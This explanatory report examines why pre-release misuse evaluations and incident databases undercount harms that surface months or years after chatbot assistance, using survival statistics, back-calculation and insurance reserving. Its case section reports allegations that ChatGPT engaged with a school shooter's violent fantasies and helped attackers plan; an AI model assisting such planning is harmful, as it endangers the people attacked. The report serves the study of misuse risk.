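# Why misuse evaluations miss harms that surface years after the AI assistance

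## What delayed harm from AI misuse means

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as defrauding someone or breaking into a computer network. Much of the concern is about chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer written questions and carry out written instructions. A chatbot's help can lead to damage within minutes, as when a fraudster pastes a generated message into an email. Delayed harm is damage that follows the help by months or years, which can happen because people keep what they have learned and any code or plans the chatbot wrote for them.

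Companies and governments judge a model's danger mostly from evidence they gather before its release or soon after its use. Nobody has yet measured harm that surfaces years after AI assistance. Researchers rely instead on AI cases, which all have short histories, on calculations, and on analogies with fields such as drug safety.

### Five steps from the assistance to the record

An invented case shows how delays can add up between an AI's assistance and the public record of the harm. In March 2023 a warehouse worker asks a chatbot to teach him programming. He learns to write small programs that run on a schedule and change entries in a database, and he has no plan to hurt anyone. In March 2025 his employer gives him notice, and he hides such a program in the firm's ordering system. In May it deletes the open orders, and the firm loses customers. The staff blame a faulty server. In October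 an outside technician finds the program, and the firm goes to the police. At the trial in June 2026, the prosecutor reads out the man's conversations with the chatbot. A newspaper covers the trial, and in August 2026 an editor adds the case to a public database of AI incidents.

| Step | In the invented case | Length | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to act | Lessons in March 2023, hidden program in March 2025 | 24 months | Latency |
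| Act to damage | Program deletes orders in May 2025 | 2 months | Latency |
| Damage to discovery | Technician finds the program in October 2025 | 5 months | Recording delay |
| Discovery to recognition of the AI's part | Prosecutor reads out the conversations in June 2026 | 8 months | Recording delay |
| Recognition to record | Editor adds the case in August 2026 | 2 months | Recording delay |

*Assistance* is help that an AI model gives to a person who later uses it to cause harm. *Latency* is the time from the assistance to the damage. *Recording delay* is the time from the damage to its entry in a record as AI-related. In the warehouse worker's case, the latency is 26 months and the recording delay is 15 months, so the damage is recorded as AI-related 41 months after the assistance.

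Latency and recording delay need separate names because they have different remedies. Faster investigators and better databases would shorten the recording delay but not the latency, which depends on the offender's motives and opportunities. In February 2025, even a perfect database would have contained nothing about the warehouse worker, because he had not yet done anything.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured real recording delays in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news reports. For 75 incidents with self-driving cars, the report came an average of 170 days after the event. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the median delay since 2021 was one day. The comparison is rough, because a few very late reports raise a mean much more than a median. In both groups, the AI's involvement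 is clear from the event itself. In the invented case, the deleted orders don't show whether an AI taught the culprit to program, which is why recognition takes up more than half of the recording delay.

A step can also fail to happen. If the warehouse worker had pleaded guilty, perhaps nobody would have read his conversations aloud, and the case would have remained known as ordinary sabotage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry, including whether anyone detects the harm and whether anyone recognizes the AI's role. A case that fails at any filter never enters the database, so until an entry appears, nobody can tell whether the recording is delayed or will never happen.

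### Which harms count as misuse

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), based on a review of more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, defines misuse as cases where the user or operator of an AI system intends harm but the developer does not. If the developer shares that intent, as with apps built to make fake nude pictures of real people, the case is "harm by design". The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because outsiders often cannot tell which model a harmful tool uses.

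Accidents differ from misuse in that nobody intends harm. An AI system may make an error, or the person supervising it may fail to catch one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar but broader distinction between malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

Users can also harm themselves. Hoffmann gives the example of a student who has a chatbot do the homework and learns less. Some of these harms accumulate over long use, including dependency and the displacement of skills, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). But a person growing dependent on a chatbot is still using it, so the company could in principle follow the change in its own data. Damage from misuse usually falls on somebody else, outside the product, and the offender may have closed the account long before the damage appears.

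Hoffmann's definition does not specify when the intent must exist. The warehouse worker had none in 2023, so his lessons count as assistance only in hindsight, and no one reading the conversations at the time could have found a harmful purpose in them. Other offenders intend harm from the first question and wait to act. Delayed harm includes both cases, but they pose different problems for anyone who screens conversations.

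Counts of misuse depend on how it is defined. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the European Union's AI Act and judges misuse against the purpose the provider intended. It therefore also counts people who carelessly cause harm by using a system outside that purpose. This report uses "misuse" more narrowly, to mean deliberate harm.

### The kinds of evidence

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the main sources that an estimate of AI risk has to combine: tests of what a model can do, studies of how much it helps people, data on its use, and incident reports.

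Before release, developers and outside evaluators measure model abilities that could help an attacker. They also do *red-teaming*, which means posing as hostile users to see what the model will do or say. Controlled trials with human participants measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than with other tools such as web search. AI companies also hold usage records, which consist of conversations and data derived from them, and publish some findings about misuse. Incident databases collect harms reported by the press and the public, and a few laws require companies to report serious incidents to an authority.

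These sources cover different points on the timeline. Tests come before any real assistance. Trials and usage records capture the assistance, or an imitation of it, and perhaps a short period afterwards. Records in incident databases begin with the damage and are traced back from there. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators often assess models early, while many important harms emerge only downstream. They are writing about models that other firms build into products and deploy at scale, but an early assessment also misses harm from offenders who wait.

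### Exposure and the observation window

*Exposure* is the amount of AI use from which harm could arise, and it is the denominator of a harm rate. For example, if crashes in a town double while the distance driven triples, crashes per kilometre fall by a third.

In an example about chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew while their share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates extend OpenAI's own figures to other companies' products, and they concern harm to users. The same method was much harder to apply to misuse, because "attackers declare nothing, and failed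 attacks go unreported". Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Dividing this year's harm by this year's use gives a reasonable rate when harm follows quickly, but the rate is too low when harm is delayed and use is growing. The damage in the ordering system, for example, happened in 2025, but the exposure behind it dates from 2023. According to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If harm in December 2025 stemmed from assistance in January 2024, dividing it by the later number of users would give a rate about a sixth as high as dividing it by the earlier number.

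The *observation window* is the period during which a test, trial or record can register an outcome. If a shop accepts returns of faulty toasters for 30 days and judges their quality by those returns, a toaster that burns out in its fifth month is not counted, and the shop may go on thinking its toasters are good. The important length is how long the window stays open after each sale. Likewise, the AI Incident Database has existed since November 2020, but it has so far provided only one month of observation for a conversation that took place last month.

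### Right censoring and right truncation

An observation window can end too early in two ways, and statisticians treat them differently.

Suppose a hundred people left the same school in 2016, and the organiser of their 2026 reunion wants to know how long after school people marry. She asks everyone in the class and finds that forty have married. She knows only that the other sixty did not marry within ten years. This is *right censoring*, in which follow-up ends before the outcome has been observed. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial on cancer studies, gives the example of a patient who has not relapsed when the study closes. Censored cases still provide some information. Here, they show that more than half the class will either marry more than ten years after leaving school or never marry.

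Now suppose that a researcher has only the marriage register, with no class list. It shows forty fairly quick marriages from the class, all within ten years, and the researcher has no way of knowing about the other sixty classmates. This is *right truncation*, in which cases enter the record only after their outcome has happened, so slower cases are missing entirely. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that censoring arises when cases enter the data at the starting event, and truncation when they enter at the final event.

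The error can be large enough to matter even when delays last only days. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms in early 2020, which was 3.49 days without a correction for right truncation and 4.69 days with one. A quarantine meant to cover 99% of cases would have lasted 10 days based on the uncorrected estimate and 14 days based on the corrected one.

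Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) show the mechanism in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, using data on people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A person whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the data only if they died in less than 16 days. For symptoms that began on 31 March, the limit was 5 days. The more recently a case began, the faster it must run its course to be included. The same is true of a database of AI incidents downloaded in December 2026. Assistance from December 2023 can appear in it only if all five steps together took under three years, and assistance from December 2025 only if they took under one.

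Researchers running a trial of AI assistance know everyone who took part, so they can count a participant who has caused no harm by the end as censored, meaning that harm could still come later. An incident database includes only people whose harm has already been recorded. Seaman and colleagues mention a medical parallel in HIV, where many people discovered their infection only when doctors diagnosed AIDS. Likewise, nobody had a reason to look for the 2023 programming lessons until someone was charged.

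### At most four years of history

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. As of December 2026, chatbots have therefore been in wide use for about four years, which is the longest possible delay between chatbot misuse and the resulting harm. This limit is slightly imprecise because OpenAI had deployed the language models GPT-3 and Codex earlier. Other kinds of AI go back further, and the deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied begin in 2017.

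The limit is tighter for cases already on record, because the recording delay must also fit within the four years. With a recording delay of 15 months, as in the invented case, a harm with a latency above 33 months could not be in a database yet. Most assistance has also had far less than four years to lead to harm, because much of the growth in use is recent.

Seaman and colleagues explain that right-truncated data cannot be used to determine what share of delays is longer than the longest one that could have entered the record. The same observed delays could arise whether nearly every case surfaces within four years or only one in a thousand does. Better statistical methods cannot recover the share of longer delays without outside information or an assumption about the shape of the delays that nobody can check against the data. So anyone who searches the records in December 2026 for chatbot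 misuse with a latency of five or ten years will find none, whether such latencies turn out to be common or never occur.

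## Documented cases: how much time passed between AI use and harm

In the best-documented attacks that people reportedly prepared with a chatbot, months passed between the AI use and the harm. Harms that people prepared without AI have sometimes taken years to occur, but they apply to AI misuse only by analogy.

### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI knew of her before the attack.

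Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had detected her account, and the company banned it after human review, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy. The company also considered telling the police, but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, which the news agency AP reported as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

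After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI found this account only after the authorities released her name, and then gave the account to the police. The public learned of the June ban on 20 February, ten days after the attack. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is time-stamped 00:30 UTC on 21 February, which was still the evening of the 20th in Canada.

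Victims and their families soon sued OpenAI. The family of a seriously injured girl had already filed a negligence claim by late April 2026, when the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs sued later, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The government of British Columbia is also suing.

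In September, OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). On 3 December, the judge refused to keep the chat logs secret, allowing only narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On 8 December, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint quoting the logs, but their allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

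The plaintiffs and OpenAI stress different dates. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year before the attack and last answered her on the day itself, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). OpenAI replies that her use of ChatGPT fell sharply in the months before the attack. Mekelburg (2026), in *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots*, reports that in October 2025 she asked ChatGPT to compile its memories of her so that she could give them to another AI model. Both accounts could be true, but each side has an interest in the dates it stresses, because a longer gap makes the link between ChatGPT and the harm look weaker.

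The delay in this case therefore depends on where the count starts. The damage came more than a year after the first alleged help but less than a day after the last. The eight months between the ban and the damage are the most reliable figure, because OpenAI dates the ban, but they are counted from the company's warning sign rather than from the end of the assistance. A follow-up on the flagged user would have had to last that long to detect the harm. Anyone who checked in December 2025 whether the person behind the June account had hurt anybody would have found nothing.

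The referral threshold can also miss delayed harm, because a reviewer who asks whether violence is imminent can read a conversation correctly and still pass over someone who will act eight months later. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the June account to the police. But the criteria still concern imminent violence, and a new threshold doesn't help with accounts that a company has already closed unless someone reviews them again.

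### Pirkkala, May 2025

On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. All three survived. He wrote in a one-page manifesto that he had spent six months preparing, reportedly with ChatGPT's help for part of the work (Solea, 2025, *Prompted to Harm*). He would therefore have started around November 2024.

The six months are the attacker's own estimate of how long he prepared. The estimate does not show when he first or last used AI, so all of the help he received could have come less than six months before the attack. The evidence that he used AI is stronger. According to *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, by the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, police found that he had made hundreds of searches with AI before the attack. The court convicted him later in 2025 but imposed no punishment because a psychiatric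 evaluation had found him not criminally responsible.

The AI's role was recognized immediately because the boy disclosed it. He emailed the manifesto to a newspaper just before the attack (Baumgartner, *AI at the Centre*, 2025), and reporters mentioned ChatGPT the same day. The AI Incident Database added its entry, *Incident 1489* (2026), only on 13 May 2026, almost a year after the attack.

He also wrote that he had planned earlier attacks. No one has reported that he carried any of them out, and if he had dropped this one too, nobody would have had a reason to examine his searches.

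### Zürich-Oerlikon and Florida State University

Two other attacks belong among the AI cases, but their latency is unclear.

On 1 October 2024, a 23-year-old student stabbed and seriously injured three five-year-old boys in the Oerlikon district of Zürich. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and allege in the indictment that he asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack. The case summary on the AI Incident Database's *AI search technology* page does not date those questions. The case has a higher entry number than an event from late June 2026, so if the editors number entries in order, they added it at least 20 months after the attack.

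The second case is the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of a man killed there says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Help with planning would have come before the attack, but this allegation alone does not establish whether it came days or months before.

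In all four cases, the evidence of AI use came to light when people were already examining a known attacker. The boy in Pirkkala supplied it himself, OpenAI recognized a name in the Tumbler Ridge case, and prosecutors brought it forward in Zürich. In Florida, it appears in a civil claim. The dates don't show whether the chatbots made any of these attacks more likely.

### Harms that took years to prepare without AI

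In three older cases, much more time passed between the first preparations and the damage. None of them involves known AI assistance, so the times below run from the start of preparation and correspond only loosely to latency.

**Aum Shinrikyo.** On 20 March 1995, members of this Japanese religious group released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the group's weapons work, partly from interviews with imprisoned members. The group began trying to develop biological weapons in 1990, but those attempts failed. It started work on chemical weapons in 1993 and used sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people at the time. The Tokyo attack came about two years after the chemical work began and five years after the first biological attempts.

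Investigators were also slow to recognise what had happened. After the Matsumoto attack, police suspected a local resident whose wife was among the poisoned, and they established Aum's responsibility only after the Tokyo attack. An earlier attack took even longer to confirm. In the summer of 1993 the group sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Kameido, a Tokyo neighbourhood. Residents complained of the smell, and officials took a sample but did not identify the bacteria. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues report in *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (2004) that laboratories tested the sample between 1999 and 2001 and found anthrax in it. By then at least six years had passed, and investigators had the testimony of arrested members to guide them. Takahashi and colleagues found no record of anyone having caught the disease.

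**XZ Utils** is a free file-compression program that most Linux systems include. A volunteer maintained it almost alone. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in a first, harmless improvement (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). Over the next year Jia Tan contributed more, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to share control of the project, which he eventually did. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, hidden code that could let an intruder into other people's computers.

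The preparation had taken almost 28 months, but the tampering was discovered only 34 days after the release. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, investigated why logins on a test machine were slightly slow and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the tainted versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, and no resulting break-in is known. A reviewer who read Jia Tan's first contribution in 2021 would have found nothing wrong with it, and the same is true of the warehouse worker's programming lessons.

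**Volt Typhoon** is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023, in *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques*, and dated its activity to mid-2021. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks "for at least five years", so since early 2019 or earlier. The victims included organisations in energy, transport, communications and water.

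The agencies believed that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis or conflict. The advisory describes that preparation but reports no disruption. By February 2024, at least five years had passed without the expected harm, so the case was right-censored at that date. It is unusual because somebody discovered the preparation before any disruption. If the agencies had learned of the intrusions only through a power cut, no record would have included the case before then.

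### The cases side by side

The table covers each step of the delay except the last, entry in a database. For the cases without AI, the second column gives the time from the start of preparation.

| Case | Assistance or preparation to act | Act to damage | Damage to discovery | Discovery to recognition of the AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | About 8 months from the ban; more than a year from the first violent chats and less than a day from the last (both alleged) | Immediate | Immediate | 10 days |
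| Pirkkala, 2025 | About 6 months of preparation, by the attacker's account | Immediate | Immediate | Same day |
| Zürich-Oerlikon, 2024 | Unclear | Immediate | Immediate | Unclear; alleged in the indictment |
| Florida State University, 2025 | Unclear | Immediate | Immediate | Unclear; alleged in a lawsuit |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo, 1995 | About 2 years from the chemical work, 5 years from the first biological attempts | Immediate | Immediate | No known AI |
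| XZ Utils, 2024 | Almost 28 months | No known damage | Backdoor found 34 days after release | No known AI |
| Volt Typhoon | At least 5 years by February 2024 | No disruption reported in the 2024 advisory | Intrusions found before any disruption | No known AI |

The AI cases include documented gaps of months between use and harm. The alleged gap in Tumbler Ridge is more than a year, but the attacker was still using chatbots during that time. No one in the four cases is known to have got help from AI, stopped using it, and caused harm years later. The only documented gaps of years are in the cases without AI.

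Those older cases are an imperfect analogy because a state or a well-funded sect can sustain an effort that a lone attacker might abandon. The three cases were also chosen because they were long, so they show that harm can take years, but not how often it does.

AI might also change how long such preparations take, depending on what causes the delay. Aum lost years to technical failure, which better technical help might have shortened. Jia Tan needed time to win a maintainer's trust, and a chatbot can draft the messages and code, but the maintainer must still come to rely on the contributor. If the agencies are right, Volt Typhoon's hackers were waiting for a crisis, and help with the intrusion would not make the crisis come sooner. It could even lengthen the wait, since an attacker who gains access sooner has longer to hold it. These are inferences from the older cases, and no study of AI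 misuse has tested them.

### Why case reports favour short gaps

The AI cases have short gaps between use and harm partly because chatbots have a short history. Cases where harm follows quickly are also more likely to become known, even within the four years since ChatGPT's release.

Investigators learn about AI use by searching a suspect's phone and computer, or from a company that checks the suspect's name against its accounts. Recent conversations are easier to find than old ones, since people replace their devices, close accounts and delete chats, and companies do not necessarily keep every conversation. An attacker who was still asking questions in the final weeks before the attack leaves records, but one who learned what he needed in 2023 and never returned to the subject may leave none. The police also have less reason to ask about a chatbot he used three years ago.

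Investigators also need a suspect. In Pirkkala, police made an arrest 12 minutes after the alarm, and in Tumbler Ridge the attacker died at the scene, so investigators knew almost at once whose conversations to look for. When Freund found the XZ backdoor, he had only the name Jia Tan, which could have belonged to anyone. If the person behind it had learned to write part of the code from a chatbot, nobody could have looked up the conversations. Investigators of fraud and computer intrusions often can't identify a suspect either. All four AI cases here are knife or gun attacks, where the attacker is physically present. That reflects which crimes lead to a thorough search of someone's past more than it reflects how people misuse AI.

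When researchers collect cases also affects which ones they find. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) reported a notable rise, using a database of that year's plots and attacks in which people used AI for planning. Their article appeared before the year ended, so the AI link in a December attack had only days to become public. A 2024 list compiled on the same schedule would have missed the Zürich-Oerlikon case unless the student's use of ChatGPT had become public within three months.

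Their database includes plots as well as completed attacks. Including plots is useful because the police may stop one before it does any damage, which leaves no latency to measure. Long preparations are probably stopped more often than short ones, since each additional month gives a friend, a parent or the police another chance to notice. Some slow cases are therefore missing from lists of completed attacks because somebody prevented them, while others are missing because they have not happened yet, and the lists alone cannot show how many there are of each.

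For these reasons, the cases are not enough to estimate a typical delay between AI use and harm. Only Tumbler Ridge and Pirkkala have usable dates. The gap was eight months for Tumbler Ridge, counted from a ban, and six months for Pirkkala, based on the attacker's recollection. The seven-month average would cover only two known attacks, measured in different ways, and would leave out any slower cases in which the harm has not happened yet.

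## A statistical model: how much delayed harm is visible at a given date

We can't tell from the known cases how long harm from AI misuse usually takes, but we can assume a latency and calculate how much harm would be on record at a given date. The calculation depends on how much harmful assistance people received in each past year and how fast that assistance leads to harm. Nobody has measured either, so the AI numbers in the worked example below are invented.

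### Adding up the past

The model covers only assistance that eventually leads to harm, which is presumably a tiny part of all AI use. Let a(s) be the number of such cases in which the assistance was given at date s, and let F(x) be the share of cases with a latency shorter than x years. If F(1) is 0.3, for example, 30% of the cases lead to harm within a year.

By a later date t, the assistance from date s has had t − s years to do its damage, so a(s) × F(t − s) of those cases have surfaced. Adding up all past dates gives the number of harms seen by date t:

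H(t) = Σ a(s) × F(t − s), for all dates s up to t

Dividing H(t) by the sum of all the a(s) gives the visible share, the fraction of the harm already set in motion that anyone could have seen by date t.

This version treats a harm as visible the moment it happens. If F instead covers both the latency and the recording delay, the visible share is smaller. Harms that are never recorded lower it further. The model also assumes that latency is the same for early and late assistance, which may be wrong if newer models shorten the preparation.

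### A worked example

Suppose AI systems give assistance that eventually leads to harm in 100 cases in 2023, 200 in 2024, 400 in 2025 and 800 in 2026, all at mid-year. Yearly doubling seems a reasonable assumption, because the earlier figures for ChatGPT's weekly users imply a doubling roughly every nine months. Nobody knows, however, whether harmful use grew as fast.

Suppose also that latency follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three years, so F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/3). A case that has not yet led to damage then has a 28% chance of doing so in the coming year, however much time has already passed.

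| Year of assistance | Cases that will end in harm | Years elapsed by the end of 2026 | Share visible | Visible harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 3.5 | 69% | 69 |
| 2024 | 200 | 2.5 | 57% | 113 |
| 2025 | 400 | 1.5 | 39% | 157 |
| 2026 | 800 | 0.5 | 15% | 123 |
| Total | 1,500 | | 31% | 462 |

At the end of 2026, about 31% of the harm is visible. If the assistance had stayed flat at 100 cases a year, the share would be about 45%. Most of the harm would still be hidden, because four years is only slightly longer than the average latency of three. Growth lowers the share because over half of the assistance dates from 2026 and has had only about six months, on average, to cause harm.

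The 462 visible harms are also a misleading sample. Their average latency is about nine months, while the true average is three years. About 70% of them occurred within a year of the assistance, compared with 28% of all 1,500 cases.

The other 1,038 harms have not yet surfaced. If all harmful assistance stopped on the last day of 2026, 294 harms would still surface in 2027, more than the 266 that surfaced in 2026. Someone who judged a perfect safeguard by the harm count in its first year would conclude that it had failed.

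These results depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. If every case took exactly three years to surface, only the 100 cases from 2023, or 7% of the total, would have surfaced by the end of 2026, and their latency would look correct. The sample is misleadingly quick because latencies vary, and some cases surface quickly even when most are slow.

### What happens when growth continues

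If growth continues for a long time, the sum reduces to two short formulas. Let g be the growth rate of harmful assistance. For yearly doubling, g is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. Let λ be the latency rate, 1 divided by the mean latency, so a mean of three years gives λ of about 0.33 per year.

Assistance u years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gu). Adding up this factor over the whole past gives 1/g, which stands for all the harm set in motion so far. Of the assistance from u years ago, a share e^(−λu) has not yet led to damage. Adding up the product of the two factors gives 1/(λ + g), which stands for the harm still hidden. The hidden share is therefore g/(λ + g), and

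visible share = λ/(λ + g)

The average latency among visible cases follows from a similar argument. A case with a latency of x years can be visible only if the assistance happened at least x years ago, and the total amount of assistance that old is smaller by a factor of e^(−gx). Cases with latency x are therefore under-represented by that factor. Multiplying it by the true distribution, which falls off as e^(−λx), gives one that falls off as e^(−(λ + g)x). This is again an exponential distribution, with

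mean latency among visible cases = 1/(λ + g)

If assistance doubles every year and the true mean delay before harm surfaces is three years, 32% of the harms from assistance given so far are visible, and their mean delay is 0.97 years.

Epidemiologists know this bias well. In *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018) studied the time from when a person is infected to when they infect someone else. Contact tracers usually start from the newly infected person and look backwards. In a growing epidemic they find too many short intervals, because people infected recently outnumber those infected long ago. In the paper's simplest epidemic model, the observed mean has exactly the form above, with the epidemic's growth rate as g.

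*Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) shows that when competing virus variants grow at steady exponential rates, a delay multiplies the observed counts by a constant and leaves their growth rate unchanged. A database of AI harms could therefore show correctly that harm doubles every year while containing only a third of that harm.

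But this holds only once growth has continued for long enough. In the worked example, 15, 55, 127 and 266 new harms surface in the years 2023 to 2026. The yearly count multiplies by 3.6, then 2.3, then 2.1, although the amount of assistance only doubles each year. An analyst who saw recorded harms grow faster than use in the early years might think that AI was becoming more dangerous per user, but the delay alone would produce the same pattern. When growth later slows, g falls and the average latency in the record rises towards its true value. Slow cases would then become more common in the databases even if offenders behaved as before.

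An early record would be full of quick harms whether harms usually surface quickly or usually surface slowly with some exceptions. The record alone therefore favours neither explanation.

### Back-calculation from AIDS cases

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in the 1980s. An untreated person with HIV typically goes 8 to 11 years without obvious symptoms (Sun, Nishiura and Xiao, 2020, *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*). The AIDS diagnoses in a given year therefore came mostly from much earlier infections, and the number of recent infections was unknown. Brookmeyer and colleagues proposed *back-calculation*, which estimates past infections from the number of diagnoses and the known distribution of delays between infection and diagnosis.

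In the invented AI example, 15.4 harms have surfaced by the end of 2023 (a calculated average, so it need not be a whole number). If latency is exponential with a mean of three years, only 15.4% of the 2023 cases can have surfaced within half a year, so there must be 100 cases from 2023 in total. By the end of 2024, 70 harms have surfaced. The 2023 cases account for 39 of these, which leaves 31 from 2024, and dividing 31 by 15.4% gives about 200 cases for 2024.

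The estimate is always least reliable for the last year. Each harm observed from that year's assistance represents about 6.5 cases, so ten extra harms by chance would add 65 cases to the estimate. The problem was worse with HIV, because hardly anyone develops AIDS within a year or two of infection. Carlin and Gelman (1993) pointed out in *Assessing Uncertainty in Backprojection* that infections could have jumped in the last year or two with almost no effect on the number of AIDS cases.

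Official estimates of HIV infection ran into this difficulty. For CDC's *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, five analysts applied back-calculation to AIDS cases diagnosed up to 1989. One analyst's result implied only about 10,000 new infections among adults and adolescents from 1986 through 1988. Data on active-duty military personnel indicated many more, so CDC based its projections on the same analyst's alternative analysis, which assumed 50,000 infections in those three years. The AIDS counts alone had not been enough to choose between the two figures.

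The answer also depends on the assumed delays. In *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation* (1992), Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell estimated the time from infection to AIDS in three groups of patients and got substantially different results. Back-calculations using each estimate fitted the reported AIDS cases equally well but gave very different histories of infection. Bacchetti and colleagues concluded that the method might be too unreliable to use without other sources of information.

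HIV researchers could also study people infected through blood transfusions, whose date of infection is easier to establish, and HIV tests later detected infections before people became ill. Sun and colleagues report that adding test results made estimates for recent years possible and somewhat less uncertain. For AI misuse, nobody has followed a group with known dates of assistance for long enough to estimate the latency, so back-calculation would have to start from a guess at it.

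### Insurers' reserves for unreported losses

Insurers must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that no one has yet reported to them. They call these losses *incurred but not reported*, or IBNR. According to HMRC's *General Insurance Manual*, a guide by the UK tax authority, the amounts are small for motor insurance but can be large for "long tail" business such as liability insurance, where a claim may arrive years or decades after the event. Insurers settle around 40% of car insurance claims in the calendar year of the accident, but only around 1% of medical malpractice losses, according to *Outstanding Claims Reserves* (Hardy, 2022), a study note for actuaries.

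The usual tool is the *run-off triangle*. Each row covers the accidents of one year, and each successive column shows the total paid for them after another year. Older years have more entries and the latest year has only one, so the table is triangular. The *chain ladder* method estimates the missing entries by assuming that payments for recent years will grow as they did for older ones. In Hardy's example, an insurer has paid 7,014 for the accidents of 2020 by the end of that year. For earlier accident years, total payments grew by an average of 44% in the following year and by less after that. Applying the same growth to 2020 gives a final cost of 11,413, so the insurer should expect to pay another 4,399.

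AI harms would fit the same table, with the year of assistance in place of the year of the accident, but only if investigators could date the assistance in every case.

The chain ladder multiplies the claims reported so far, so one unusually large early claim can distort the result. *The Actuary and IBNR*, by Bornhuetter and Ferguson, describes an alternative that starts from the losses an insurer originally expected. In its example, past patterns imply that 60.6% of the losses from 1971 accidents had been reported by the end of that year. Multiplying the remaining 39.4% by expected losses of $7.6 million gives a reserve of about $3 million, regardless of the actual early claims. The paper suggests this approach for new or unusual long-tail lines of insurance, which are the closest match to AI misuse. But an insurer can base its expectation on premiums and similar business, and no one has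 a comparable basis for estimating the number of delayed harms from chatbots.

Asbestos, which causes cancers decades after exposure, shows how far reserves can go wrong even with a long history to learn from. The rating firm AM Best estimates what asbestos claims will eventually cost US property and casualty insurers. It raised its estimate by $10 billion to $85 billion in 2012 (Claims Journal, 2012) and by another $15 billion to $100 billion in 2016 (Insurance Journal, 2016). The estimate has since stayed at $100 billion, the figure in AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, which uses data to the end of 2024.

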